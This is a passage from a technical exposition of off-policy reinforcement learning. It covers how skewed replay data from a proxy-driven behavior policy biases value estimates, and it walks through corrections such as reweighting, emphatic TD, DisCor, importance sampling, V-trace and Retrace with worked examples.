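Deep Q-learning systems usually draw transitions uniformly from the buffer. As Fujimoto and colleagues point out, this weights each error by how common the transition is. If $\mu(s,a)$ is a pair's share of the buffer and $y(s,a)$ is its average target, the learner minimizes

$$L(\theta) = \sum_{s,a} \mu(s,a)\,\big(Q_\theta(s,a) - y(s,a)\big)^2,$$

apart from a noise term that the parameters $\theta$ don't affect.

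In a table, each entry appears in only one term of the sum. The derivative for that entry is $2\mu(s,a)\,(Q(s,a)-y(s,a))$, which is zero at $Q = y$ for any share above zero. The weighting also does no harm to a model that can match all the targets at once, because its lowest possible loss is zero whatever the shares are. In both cases, the shares affect only the speed of learning. Gradient descent with step size $\eta$ multiplies the error of a table entry by $1 - 2\eta\mu(s,a)$ at each step, so an entry with 1/400 of another's data needs about 400 times as many steps to reduce its error by the same factor.

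The shares change the solution itself when the model can't match every target. Suppose the office robot chooses between a wide brush (x) and a narrow one (y). On open floor the wide brush is better by 1, but among desks it knocks things over and is worse by 4. The model has a single parameter $\theta$ for the advantage of x over y in both places. The camera sees open floor best, so under the proxy the robot spends 90 percent of its time there. It has tried both brushes many times in both places. The learner minimizes

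$$0.9\,(\theta - 1)^2 + 0.1\,(\theta + 4)^2,$$

which gives $\theta = 0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-4) = 0.5$, so it picks the wide brush everywhere. The deployed robot works in both places equally often, and there the average advantage is −1.5. Using the wide brush everywhere costs it 1.5 per decision compared with the narrow one.

Ten times as much data from the same behavior policy would shrink the random error by a factor of about three, but the estimate would still center on 0.5. If desks make up a share $p$ of the buffer, the estimate is $1 - 5p$, so the learner picks the wrong brush whenever $p$ is below 20 percent.

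With equal weights, the learner would use the narrow brush everywhere, which is still wrong on open floor. A model with a second parameter would learn both +1 and −4 from the original 90/10 buffer and earn 0.5 more per decision than using the narrow brush alone. In a plain regression like this one, making the model more expressive therefore works better than reweighting the data. This comparison is less clear with bootstrapping, because the targets then contain the model's own errors.

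### Fixed points under the wrong weights

Temporal-difference (TD) learning is the family of methods, including Q-learning, that train value estimates on bootstrapped targets. Its theory is clearest for a simpler task than finding the best policy, which is to estimate the values of one fixed policy with a linear model. Let $\Phi$ hold the features of each state, $w$ the parameters, $R$ the expected rewards, $P$ the transition probabilities under the policy being evaluated, and $D$ each state's share of the data. TD learning aims for parameters that satisfy

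$$\Phi w = \Pi_D\,(R + \gamma P \Phi w).$$

The projection $\Pi_D$ replaces a list of values with the closest list the model can represent, where $D$ weights the squared errors. The solution is called a fixed point because updating and projecting it again leaves it unchanged.

If $D$ matches how often the evaluated policy visits each state in the long run, the error of the fixed point is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the smallest error the model could achieve. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved this by showing that, under those weights, averaging over next states can't enlarge an error, so each update shrinks it by at least the factor $\gamma$. Under weights from another policy, averaging can enlarge an error. *The Fixed Points of Off-Policy TD* (Kolter, 2011) shows that the fixed point's error then has no upper limit, even if the model can represent the true values almost perfectly.

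His example has two states. From either one, the next state is equally likely to be the first or the second, so the evaluated policy visits them equally often. The discount factor is 0.99. The true values are 1 and 1.05, and the model estimates them as $w$ and $1.051w$, so the estimates are almost exactly right when $w$ is near 1. Solving the equation when the data contain the states in other proportions gives the following estimates.

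| Share of the first state in the data | Estimated values at the fixed point |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.998 and 1.049 |
| 70% | 1.31 and 1.38 |
| 71% | 3.68 and 3.86 |
| 71.1% | 10.5 and 11.0 |
| 72% | 0.54 and 0.57 |
| 90% | 0.96 and 1.01 |

These results assume unlimited data. A proxy that raises the share from 70 to 71 percent nearly triples the estimates, and a learner comparing the first state with an alternative worth 2 would then choose wrongly. The low error at 90 percent is also misleading, because above about 71.1 percent the usual small updates move $w$ away from the fixed point. Finding it requires a method that solves the equation directly or one designed to converge on off-policy data. *Average-Reward Off-Policy Policy Evaluation with Function Approximation* (2021) notes that the fixed point can be arbitrarily poor whenever the model can't represent the values exactly.

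### How the parameters diverge

The lecture slides *Off-policy methods with approximation* illustrate the movement away from a fixed point with two states whose estimated values are $w$ and $2w$. The first state leads to the second with no reward. Suppose $w$ is 10, the discount factor $\gamma$ is close to 1 and the step size $\alpha$ is 0.1. The target for the first state is about 20, so the update raises $w$ to about 11. The second state's estimate rises to about 22 as a result, and the next update raises $w$ to about 12.1. Each update multiplies $w$ by $1 + \alpha(2\gamma - 1)$, which exceeds 1 whenever $\gamma$ is above 0.5.

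An agent following the evaluated policy would also update the second state after each visit, and the rewards it found there would bring $w$ back down. A policy driven by a proxy can repeatedly enter the second state and then take an action that the evaluated policy never takes. Those transitions get a weight of zero, so nothing corrects the estimate.

Baird's counterexample (1995) is a complete task with the same flaw. It has seven states, two actions and no rewards, so every true value is 0. The "solid" action leads to the seventh state, and the "dashed" action leads to one of the other six at random. The behavior policy picks dashed six times in seven, while the evaluated policy always picks solid. The estimated value of state $i$ is $2w_i + w_8$ for the first six states and $w_7 + 2w_8$ for the seventh.

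The slides start with $w_7 = 10$ and all other parameters at 1. The first six states have an estimate of 3, the seventh has 12, and the target for all of them is 0.99 × 12 = 11.88. Updates from each of the first six states raise the shared parameter $w_8$ in proportion to the error of 8.88, while updates from the seventh lower it in proportion to only 0.24. As $w_8$ rises, the estimate for the seventh state rises twice as fast, which raises every target. The parameters go to infinity for any positive step size, even if exact averages replace the random samples.

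The estimates diverge because the learner takes small steps in shared parameters while giving the states the wrong weights. The model can represent any set of values for the seven states, so limited expressiveness is not the cause. If the learner refitted the model completely to each new set of targets, the estimates would converge as they do in a table. According to the slides, updating the states as often as the evaluated policy visits them is enough to guarantee convergence.

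Similar counterexamples exist for Q-learning. The slides report no known case of divergence when the behavior policy stays close to the learner's own, such as the learner's policy with occasional random actions. A behavior policy that pursues a proxy need not stay that close.

Gradient-TD methods, which appeared around 2009, remain stable under off-policy data with a linear model. But *A Generalized Projected Bellman Error for Off-policy Value Estimation in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that they have the same fixed point as ordinary TD learning. In Kolter's example with a share of 71 percent, they would converge to an estimate of 3.68 for a state worth 1.

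### Labels for episodes that score well on the proxy

The data can become even narrower if designers can't afford to measure the true reward in every episode. To save money, they may judge mainly the episodes with high proxy scores, since those look promising.

Suppose the robot completes 900 episodes on open floor and 100 among desks. Designers label half of the open-floor episodes, which score well, and a tenth of the desk episodes, so the learner has 450 labeled episodes from open floor and 10 from among the desks. Desk episodes make up 10 percent of the buffer but only 2.2 percent of the labeled episodes, which raises the estimated advantage of the wide brush from 0.5 to 0.89.

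Selective labeling can also bias reward estimates stored in a table. Suppose that sweeping fast near the rug removes the dirt half the time, for a true reward of 1, and pushes it under the rug the other half, for a true reward of 0. The camera gives a higher score when the dirt goes under the rug because it disappears sooner. If designers label 80 percent of the high-scoring episodes and 20 percent of the others, the average label for fast sweeping is 0.2 instead of the true 0.5. Even though every label is correct, collecting more data this way would only bring the estimate closer to 0.2.

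Designers can correct both distortions by dividing each labeled episode's weight by the probability that they would label it. In the first case the weights are 2 and 10, which restores the proportions of 900 to 100. In the second, the average returns to 0.5. The correction works only if designers choose episodes at random, with known probabilities above zero. It fails if they label only the top half by proxy score, because the other half then has no chance of being labeled.

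Labeling high-scoring episodes shows designers where the proxy overrates behavior but not where it underrates behavior, which is the more important error in the two-turn example. "Right, down" goes against the proxy at both turns, so designers would label it among the last. Even if the buffer contains it, the learner may never receive its reward of 1.

### Reweighting states toward the deployed policy

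The most direct correction for skewed data multiplies each squared error by the ratio of how often the deployed policy visits a pair to how often the buffer contains it:

$$\rho(s,a) = \frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}.$$

In the brush example, the ratios are 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for open floor and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for the desks. The estimate becomes −1.5, and the robot uses the narrow brush.

Here the designers know the deployed frequencies. In a longer task they depend on the learned policy, which never ran. The DICE methods (short for distribution correction estimation), which Nachum and colleagues began with DualDICE in 2019, estimate the ratio from stored transitions. They use the fact that the visits to a pair under a policy must equal the episodes that start there plus the arrivals from elsewhere. With discounting, this means that for every function $f$ of states and actions,

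$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[\rho(s,a)\,\big(f(s,a) - \gamma f(s',a')\big)\big] = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(s_0,a_0)\big],$$

where the learned policy chooses $a'$ and $a_0$, and $s_0$ is a starting state. The algorithm searches for the $\rho$ that comes closest to satisfying this for all the functions $f$ that it considers. It doesn't need to know the behavior policy's probabilities, which is convenient when that policy kept changing as it trained on the proxy, and it avoids multiplying action-probability ratios step by step. When the learned policy changes, though, the ratios change too, and the algorithm has to estimate them again.

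Even exact ratios make the estimate noisier. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size, which is the number of unweighted samples that would give about the same precision. For weights that average 1, it is the following share of the real sample size:

$$\frac{n_{\text{eff}}}{n} = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[\rho^2]} = \frac{1}{0.9 \times 0.56^2 + 0.1 \times 5^2} = 0.36.$$

Suppose the deployed policy visits two states equally often, but the rarer one makes up only a share $p$ of the buffer. Reweighting the buffer to match the policy gives an effective sample size of $4p(1-p)$ times the number of transitions. For a thousand transitions, that is 360 when $p$ is 10 percent, about 40 when it is 1 percent, and about 4 when it is 0.1 percent.

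Selective labels make this much worse. If the 10 labeled desk episodes must receive half of the total weight, the 460 labels have an effective sample size of 39. If the designers had instead used the 460 labels on all 100 desk episodes and 360 of the others, the effective sample size would have been 313. When labels are the main expense, choosing the right episodes to label is a far cheaper correction than reweighting afterwards.

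### Emphatic weighting

Emphatic TD learning is a different answer, which Sutton, Mahmood and White (2015) proposed in *An Emphatic Approach to the Problem of Off-policy Temporal-Difference Learning*. It gives more weight to states whose estimates other states use in their targets. In its simplest form, the learner keeps a running number

$$F_t = 1 + \gamma\,\rho_{t-1}\,F_{t-1},$$

where $\rho_{t-1}$ is now the importance weight of the previous action, meaning the evaluated policy's probability of taking it divided by the behavior policy's. The update at step $t$ is multiplied by $F_t$ and by the current action's importance weight. On average, a state's weight is its share of the data plus the discounted visits that the evaluated policy would make to it, starting from the states in the data.

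This has a strong effect in both counterexamples. In Kolter's example with a share of 90 percent, the first state gets 50.4 percent of the total weight, and the estimates are 0.999 and 1.050. In Baird's, the seventh state gets 99.1 percent of the weight, so the other six no longer push $w_8$ upward. With linear models, emphatic TD learning is stable both on-policy and off-policy. *Emphatic TD Bellman Operator is a Contraction* (2015) adds limits on the error of the emphatic TD solution, which it describes as the first for any off-policy evaluation method under general policies.

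The weakness is variance. In Baird's example, the importance weight is 7 for a solid action and 0 for a dashed one. Ten solid actions in a row occur once in 282 million attempts and push $F$ above 250 million. The average is correct only because it includes such events, and a run of realistic length will almost never contain one. The more strongly the proxy discourages the actions the evaluated policy takes, the larger the importance weights on those actions become.

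Kolter proposes a correction without running products. It looks for state weights as close as possible to those of the data, under the condition that updating and projecting never enlarges a function the model can represent. In his example, the condition allows the first state a share of up to about 51 percent, well away from the point where the error explodes. The error of the fixed point is then at most

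$$\frac{1 + \gamma\kappa}{1-\gamma}$$

times the best possible one, where $\kappa$ is at least 1 and grows as the chosen weights depart from the evaluated policy's own. With a discount factor of 0.99, this factor is at least 199, compared with 100 for on-policy data. Kolter calls the bound quite loose, and in simulations his method improved on ordinary off-policy TD learning. How best to restrict the weights when samples are limited remained an open problem.

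### DisCor: trusting accurate targets first

In Q-learning, training on states in proportion to how often the learner visits them isn't always best. *DisCor* (Kumar, Gupta and Levine, 2020) finds that even agents that collect their own data can fail to correct their errors. It illustrates the cause with a tree of seven states in which only the last level gives rewards. The correct values of the upper states depend on the last level, but the agent visits each state there less often than the ones above. The learner therefore keeps training the upper states on wrong targets, and shared parameters spread the errors.

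Kumar and colleagues tested small tasks in which the learner had every transition, so exploration played no role. Training on the current policy's state frequencies sometimes settled on poor values, although the network could represent the right ones. Training on a replay buffer did so less often but was unstable. They also prove that for some tasks with $H$ levels, both ways of weighting the data need on the order of $\gamma^{-H}$ complete refits, if they converge at all. This bound can be weak when the discount factor $\gamma$ is close to 1. With 100 levels, $\gamma^{-H}$ is about 38,000 for a discount factor of 0.9 but only 2.7 for 0.99.

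Their algorithm, DisCor, trains a second network $\Delta$ to estimate the error that has accumulated in each value. It works in three steps:

1. For a transition to $s'$, the learner computes the usual target $y$ and notes the action $a'$ with the highest estimated value in $s'$.
2. It trains $\Delta(s,a)$ toward $|Q(s,a) - y| + \gamma\,\Delta(s',a')$, the error at this pair plus the error carried back from the next one.
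3. It weights the transition in the main loss by $\exp(-\gamma\,\Delta(s',a')/\tau)$, where $\tau$ sets how strongly the weights respond to errors.

In the two-turn example, suppose the estimated error at turn 2 is 1 and $\tau$ is 0.5. The action "right" then gets a weight of $e^{-2}$, or about 0.14. The other actions end the episode, so they keep a weight of 1. The learner corrects its value estimates for turn 2 before relying on them to estimate the value of "right".

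Kumar and colleagues added DisCor to SAC, a standard algorithm for continuous actions. On a benchmark where one agent learns ten robot-arm tasks together, SAC with DisCor had 1.5 times the success rate of plain SAC. After 500,000 steps, it had made progress on seven of the tasks, compared with three for plain SAC. It also learned faster or ended with a higher success rate on most of six separate robot-arm tasks. Adding DisCor to a deep Q-network usually improved its performance on three Atari games. The benefit was small on standard walking and running tasks, which SAC already solves. Prioritized replay, which favors transitions with large errors, did poorly on the robot-arm tasks. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to wrong targets, which can produce large errors even when the estimate is right.

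In all these experiments, the agent collected data with its own policy, using the same reward it learned from. DisCor addresses how errors spread between states, but a skew toward states the proxy favors can remain. In the brush example, the targets contain no bootstrapped estimates, so DisCor gives every transition the same weight and the estimate stays at 0.5.

### Reweighting whole episodes

For pessimistic learners, the skew has a further cost, because they stay close to the average behavior in the buffer. Hong, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Harnessing Mixed Offline Reinforcement Learning Datasets via Trajectory Weighting*, change that average instead of the algorithm. The learner draws transitions from episode $i$, which has return $G_i$, with a weight of

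$$w_i = \frac{\exp(G_i/\alpha)}{\sum_j \exp(G_j/\alpha)}.$$

The method first rescales the returns to between 0 and 1. Training concentrates on the best episodes when $\alpha$ is small and approaches uniform sampling as $\alpha$ grows. A second version replaces the return with its difference from the average return for the same starting state, so that episodes don't gain weight just because they began in a state where returns are usually high.

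In the two-turn example with $\alpha = 0.1$, the share of "right, down" rises from 0.25 percent of episodes to 28 percent. At turn 1, right is then 0.39 times as common as left. This is above the 0.3 threshold in discrete BCQ, so the algorithm now considers right, which it excluded on the original data regardless of the number of episodes. At turn 2, nearly all the weight is on down, so the algorithm finds the best policy.

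Hong and colleagues tested the method with CQL, IQL, TD3+BC and plain imitation on 62 datasets of simulated robots. Thirty-two of these mixed data from a random policy with 1, 5, 10 or 50 percent from an expert or moderately good one. Both versions of the weighting beat uniform sampling at every percentage. With only 5 to 10 percent of good data, the algorithms did at least as well as they did when sampling uniformly from purely expert data. Keeping only the top 10 percent of episodes helped less and failed when just 1 percent were good. On 30 ordinary datasets, where good episodes are more common, the weighting made little difference to the offline algorithms. Mark and colleagues use a simpler, related method that samples rewarded transitions more often.

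Weighting episodes by outcome introduces another bias when outcomes are random. Suppose an action gives a reward of 1 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, so its value is 0.1. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the rewarded episodes get 22,000 times the weight of the others, and the action appears to be worth more than 0.99. A learner would prefer it to a guaranteed reward of 0.5. Hong and colleagues prove their result only for deterministic environments and give a counterexample for stochastic ones. The method still beat uniform sampling on control tasks with random transitions, but they tested it there only with CQL.

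The method also needs the true return of every complete episode. A designer who labels only episodes with high proxy scores can't compute weights for the rest, so any rare good behavior in them gets no extra weight.

### When the count is zero

All these corrections reweight transitions already in the buffer, so they cannot make up for transitions the buffer lacks. Kumar and colleagues identify this as a limitation of DisCor and suggest that future methods change which transitions the agent collects.

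Having one transition for a state-action pair is only slightly better than having none. That transition carries all the weight for the pair, and if rewards are random, the estimate depends on a single draw however the transition is weighted.

The effective sample size doesn't reveal missing data either. If the robot never worked among the desks, all the transitions in its buffer are from open floor. Their normalized weights are equal, so the computed effective sample size is 100 percent. The estimated advantage of the wide brush is +1, which is further from −1.5 than the uncorrected estimate from the 90/10 buffer. Designers can detect the missing data only by comparing the buffer with states the deployed policy is likely to reach, for example by running that policy briefly and checking how many of the states it reaches have close matches in the buffer.

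## Value targets that contain the proxy policy's later choices

Many algorithms train on targets built from the true rewards that followed an action over several steps or the rest of the episode. When a proxy drives the behavior policy, such a target measures the value of taking the action and then following the proxy policy.

### Returns that include the proxy's actions

The $n$-step target for an action $a_t$ adds up $n$ observed rewards and then uses the learner's own estimate:

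$$\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k} + \gamma^n \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+n},a').$$

With $n = 1$, this is the Q-learning target. If $n$ reaches the end of the episode, it is the observed return.

In the two-turn example, a learner trained on returns assigns "right" a value of 0.05 and prefers "left", which is worth 0.5. One-step Q-learning assigns "right" a value of 1 once the buffer contains a "down".

*Bias-reduced Multi-step Hindsight Experience Replay for Efficient Multi-goal Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a formula for the shortfall when both policies are deterministic. If $\pi$ is the policy the learner wants to evaluate and $Q$ holds its values, the $n$-step target falls short by

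$$\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\gamma^i\,\big[Q(s_{t+i},\pi(s_{t+i})) - Q(s_{t+i},a_{t+i})\big].$$

The target falls short by 1 in an episode with "up" and by 0 in an episode with "down", for an average shortfall of 0.95. If $\pi$ is the best policy, no term can be negative, so the average target is never too high. The formula comes from work on hindsight relabeling, in which an agent pursues one goal and the learner relabels the episode with another goal the agent happened to reach. Decoupled learning also relabels data from a policy that was pursuing something else. In the hindsight experiments, this bias was the main reason plain multi-step targets performed poorly.

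Shorter returns reduce the bias but don't remove it. *Adaptive Trade-Offs in Off-Policy Learning* (Rowland, Dabney and Munos, 2019) shows that uncorrected $n$-step updates converge to the value of a policy that alternates between making one choice of its own and following the behavior policy for $n-1$ steps. Suppose the best policy earns a reward of 1 by making five choices in a row against the proxy, and any other choice ends the episode with no reward. With a 5 percent deviation rate, the learner values the first choice as follows.

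| Steps in the target | Learned value of the first choice |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.0025 |
| 3 | 0.000125 |
| 5 | 0.00000625 |

Some algorithms average targets of all lengths and give longer ones less weight. One, Peng's Q(λ), gives the one-step target a weight of $1-\lambda$. According to *Revisiting Peng's Q(λ) for Modern Reinforcement Learning* (2021), if the behavior policy is fixed, Peng's Q(λ) converges to the values of the best policy that follows the behavior policy a fraction $\lambda$ of the time. In the two-turn example, "right" then has a value of $1 - 0.95\lambda$, and the learner chooses it only if $\lambda$ is below about 0.53.

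### Why ignoring the bias often works

Multi-step targets carry rewards back to earlier states in fewer updates. A reward 100 steps away needs at least 100 successive updates to affect the starting state's value with one-step targets, but as few as ten with ten-step targets. Rowland and colleagues note that two leading Atari agents, Rainbow and R2D2, used uncorrected returns because these performed better than corrected ones. Fedus, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay*, found that uncorrected $n$-step returns were uniquely helpful for learning from larger replay buffers, although they lack a theoretical justification. Interest in uncorrected returns has recently revived in offline learning too, according to *Variance-Averse n-Step Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Long-Horizon Environments* (2026).

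Uncorrected targets may work in agents like Rainbow because the buffer comes from recent versions of the learner, so the later choices in the data improve as the learner does. A policy trained on a proxy instead gets better at earning the proxy reward. *Skill or Luck?* (2024) offers another explanation, that uncorrected targets can work when single actions hardly affect the return. Both explanations fit the formula for the shortfall, which is small if the two policies mostly agree or if their disagreements barely reduce the true return. A proxy that opposes the true reward at an important choice meets neither condition.

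Learning the behavior policy's values can also work well if the learner improves on that policy only once. Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021), in *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, estimated those values and took a single, constrained improvement step. This beat the previously reported results of more elaborate algorithms on a large part of D4RL, a standard set of offline benchmarks. In the two-turn example, one improvement step produces a policy that would go down at turn 2 but still goes left at turn 1, because the value of "right" is based on the proxy's choice at turn 2. This policy earns 0.5, compared with 0.4775 for the behavior policy. A second step would raise the return to 1, but it requires evaluating the improved policy from the proxy's data. Brandfonbrener and colleagues suspect that their method does well partly because the benchmark environments and behavior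 policies have a favorable structure.

### Importance weights and their variance

The classic correction reweights each return by how much more likely the learner's policy was to produce it. The probability of a sequence of events is a product of action probabilities, which depend on the policy, and transition probabilities, which don't. In the ratio between two policies, the transition probabilities cancel:

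$$w = \prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\pi(a_k\mid s_k)}{\beta(a_k\mid s_k)}, \qquad \mathbb{E}_\beta[w\,G] = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G].$$

Here $G$ is the return, $\beta$ is the behavior policy, and the product covers the $K$ choices after the action whose value the learner is estimating. The correction requires $\beta$ to give nonzero probability to every action $\pi$ might take.

When "right" is evaluated for a policy that always goes down, an episode with "down" has weight 1/0.05 = 20 and an episode with "up" has weight 0. The mean is 0.05 × 20 = 1, which is correct. The mean square is 0.05 × 400 = 20, so the variance is 20 − 1 = 19. After 1,000 episodes, the buffer contains about 50 visits to turn 2, so the standard error is $\sqrt{19/50}$, or about 0.62. With 50 visits, the estimate is 20/50 = 0.4 times the number of downs. The learner wrongly prefers "left" if there is at most one down, which has a 28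 percent chance of happening. One-step Q-learning makes this mistake only if there are no downs, which has an 8 percent chance.

With $K$ consecutive choices against the proxy, the weight is $20^K$ with probability $1/20^K$ and 0 otherwise. The mean is still 1, but the variance is $20^K - 1$.

| Choices against the proxy | Variance | Visits needed for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 1,900 |
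| 2 | 399 | 39,900 |
| 3 | 7,999 | about 800,000 |
| 5 | about 3.2 million | about 320 million |

The variance comes from disagreement between the policies, so it can stay low even in a long episode. If the learner agrees with the proxy at ten choices in a row, each ratio is 1/0.95 and the variance is only 0.67. Schäfer and colleagues measured unstable importance weights in decoupled learning.

Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of visits often makes the estimate much steadier, but adds some bias in small samples. In the example, the estimate is exactly 1 once the data contain one down. Another variant weights each reward only by the choices made before it, but this changes nothing if the only reward comes at the end. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) proves that this variant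 doesn't always reduce variance in tasks of finite length. Weighting by the state-distribution ratios that the DICE methods estimate doesn't always reduce it either. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) adds that, with very many states, no method can avoid exponential growth in the required data without further assumptions.

### Clipping the weights

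Capping the weights is a simple way to limit the variance. In the two-turn example, a cap of $c$ reduces the mean for "right" to $0.05c$.

| Cap on the weight | Mean estimate for "right" | Standard error after 50 visits |
|---|---|---|
| 20 or more | 1 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

With any cap below 10, the learner prefers "left", and more data only makes it more certain of that preference. With a cap of 1, "right" has the same value as under the proxy.

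V-trace, which Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *IMPALA*, introduced for training on many machines at once, applies the cap in a less harmful place. It multiplies the difference between the target and the current estimate by the capped weight, so a small weight slows an update without pulling the estimate toward zero. The values it converges to belong to a policy between the learner's and the behavior policy:

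$$\pi_{\bar\rho}(a\mid s) \;\propto\; \min\big(\bar\rho\,\beta(a\mid s),\ \pi(a\mid s)\big),$$

where $\bar\rho$ is the cap. Suppose the learner's policy goes down 90 percent of the time and the cap is 1. The minimum is 0.05 for "down" and 0.1 for "up", so V-trace evaluates a policy that goes down only a third of the time. It values turn 2 at 0.33 instead of 0.9, which is again below the value of "left". If the learner goes down 99 percent of the time, the estimate rises to 0.83, and for a policy that always goes down it is correct.

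Espeholt and colleagues designed V-trace for behavior policies that lag a few updates behind the learner. The ratios are then usually close to 1, so capping them changes little. A proxy policy can differ from the learner throughout training, so the cap can have a larger effect. V-trace's second cap limits how far later rewards influence earlier values, which affects the speed of learning but not the values it converges to.

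### How Retrace avoids the bias

Retrace, by Munos, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2016), in *Safe and efficient off-policy reinforcement learning*, uses later rewards only for as long as the behavior policy does what the learner's policy might have done. Its target is

$$Q(s_0,a_0) + \sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{t}c_i\Big)\,\delta_t, \qquad c_i = \lambda\min\Big(1,\frac{\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}{\beta(a_i\mid s_i)}\Big),$$

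where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1, and $\delta_t$ is the one-step error

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\,Q(s_{t+1},a) - Q(s_t,a_t).$$

Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and the learner's policy always goes down. If "up" follows "right" in the data, the factor $c_1$ is 0, and the target for "right" is the learner's current estimate for "down", as in one-step learning. If "down" follows, the ratio of 20 is capped at 1, and the target is the observed reward of 1. Once the learner's estimate for "down" is 1, the two targets are equal.

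The cap causes no lasting bias because every $\delta_t$ averages zero when the estimates are correct, and multiplying it by a smaller factor keeps that average at zero. Munos and colleagues prove that, for any factors between 0 and the full ratio, each exact update multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, whatever the behavior policy. They also prove that the estimates converge to the optimal values if the learner's policy becomes increasingly greedy, under mild conditions on the starting estimates. The behavior policy doesn't have to become greedy, which matters in decoupled learning because nothing pushes the proxy policy toward the learner's.

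Retrace removes the bias of multi-step targets, but it learns more slowly when the proxy policy takes the learner's preferred actions less often. Suppose the learner's policy is deterministic, the discount factor is 0.99, and the proxy policy takes the learner's preferred action 95 percent of the time. The theorem then guarantees that each exact update multiplies the error by at most 0.83. If the proxy policy takes that action only 5 percent of the time, the factor is 0.9895, close to the 0.99 of one-step learning, so Retrace loses nearly all the speed advantage of multi-step targets.

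*Q(λ) with Off-Policy Corrections* (2016) avoids probability ratios. It adjusts each later reward by the difference between the estimated value of the learner's policy and that of the action taken. Munos and colleagues report that this is certain to converge only if $\lambda$ is below $(1-\gamma)/(\gamma\varepsilon)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\varepsilon$ measures how much the policies differ. In the two-turn example, $\varepsilon$ is 1.9 for a learner that always goes down at turn 2. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, $\lambda$ would have to be below about 0.005, which would make the method nearly the same as one-step learning.

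Rowland and colleagues prove that no update rule can have low variance, fast convergence and low bias in every environment if the learner's policy spends much of its time on state-action pairs that the data probably lack. As a compromise, they propose applying Retrace to a mixture of the learner's policy and the behavior policy. If the learner's policy makes up a share $\alpha$ of the mixture, the value of "right" is $0.05 + 0.95\alpha$, so the learner makes the correct choice when $\alpha$ is above about 0.47. A moderate bias is therefore acceptable if it doesn't change which action looks best.

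### Values for whole action sequences

*Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking* (2025) trains the value network to estimate the value of a whole sequence of actions, so the later actions are part of its input. The network would value "right, up" at 0 and "right, down" at 1, and the learner could pick the better sequence if the data contain it. Rewards still move back several steps at a time.

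This works less well if good later actions depend on what happens along the way. Suppose a light at turn 2 shows whether "up" or "down" will give a reward of 1, each with equal probability, and the behavior policy follows the light. Every "right, down" in the data then earns 1, but an agent that commits to this sequence at turn 1 earns 0.5 on average. The value network overestimates the sequence because it has to score both actions without the light, which the behavior policy saw before choosing its second action. *Decoupled Q-Chunking* (2025) calls this error open-loop bias and gives conditions under which the agent can reduce it by reconsidering its plan at every step.

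### Information that the learner lacks

The same error can occur with single actions. Suppose the office robot can clean either a corridor, for a reward of 0.6, or a meeting room. The reward for the room is 1 if it is empty and 0 if it is occupied, and it is empty half of the time. The behavior policy has a motion sensor and enters only when the room is empty, but the deployed robot will have no sensor, and the buffer doesn't record the sensor's readings. The reward for the meeting room is therefore always 1 in the data. A learner trained on these data always chooses the room and gets an average reward of 0.5, less than the 0.6 it would get for the corridor.

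Each action makes up half of the data, so the concentrability coefficient is at most 2, and every label is correct. The data answer a different question from the one the learner needs answered. If $u$ is the hidden reading, the two averages are

$$\underbrace{\sum_u P(u\mid s,a)\,R(s,u,a)}_{\text{in the data: }1} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \underbrace{\sum_u P(u\mid s)\,R(s,u,a)}_{\text{for the learner: }0.5}.$$

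They differ because the behavior policy's choice of $a$ carries information about $u$. A hidden variable that affects both the action and its outcome is called an unobserved confounder. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that standard off-policy learning is justified only if there are none. One-step Q-learning is no longer protected either, because a confounder can distort the next states in the data as it does the rewards.

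The bias can also make an action look worse than it is. If the proxy counts visible dirt and occupied rooms are dirtier, the behavior policy might enter the meeting room only when it is occupied. The room would then appear to be worth 0.

The corrections described so far don't help. A pessimistic learner penalizes rare actions, but entering the room is common. Importance weights based on how often the action appears in the data give 0.5 × 2 × 1 = 1, the same wrong value. If the learner acts for itself and always enters the room, those episodes average 0.5, but mixing them with the old ones keeps the estimate too high. With equal numbers of old and new episodes, the room's combined average is 0.67, still above the corridor's 0.6. The learner needs more than twice as many new episodes as old ones before it switches to the corridor.

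*Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same problem in a windy corridor. The demonstrator feels the wind and moves forward only when it is favorable, so a learner that can't sense the wind greatly overvalues moving forward. In *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an expert agent saw the full screen of an Atari game, but the learner couldn't see the opponent's position or the score. Adding the expert's data made a deep Q-network learn worse. A variant trained for the worst environment consistent with the data did better than the standard network across twelve games with hidden information.

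### How large the error can become

In *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020) show that weak confounding can add up over many decisions. In their example, a hidden coin flip determines whether an episode's reward is 1 or 0, and actions have no effect on it. The coin also influences which of two actions the behavior policy takes at each step. They measure this influence by $\Gamma$, the largest factor by which the hidden variable can change the odds of an action. With $\Gamma = 2$, the policy takes the first action 59 percent of the time after heads and 41 percent after tails.

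Always taking the first action is really worth 0.5, as is never taking it. But episodes that contain only the first action come disproportionately from heads. With unlimited data, importance sampling values the policy that always takes it at

$$\frac{\Gamma^{T/2}}{1+\Gamma^{T/2}},$$

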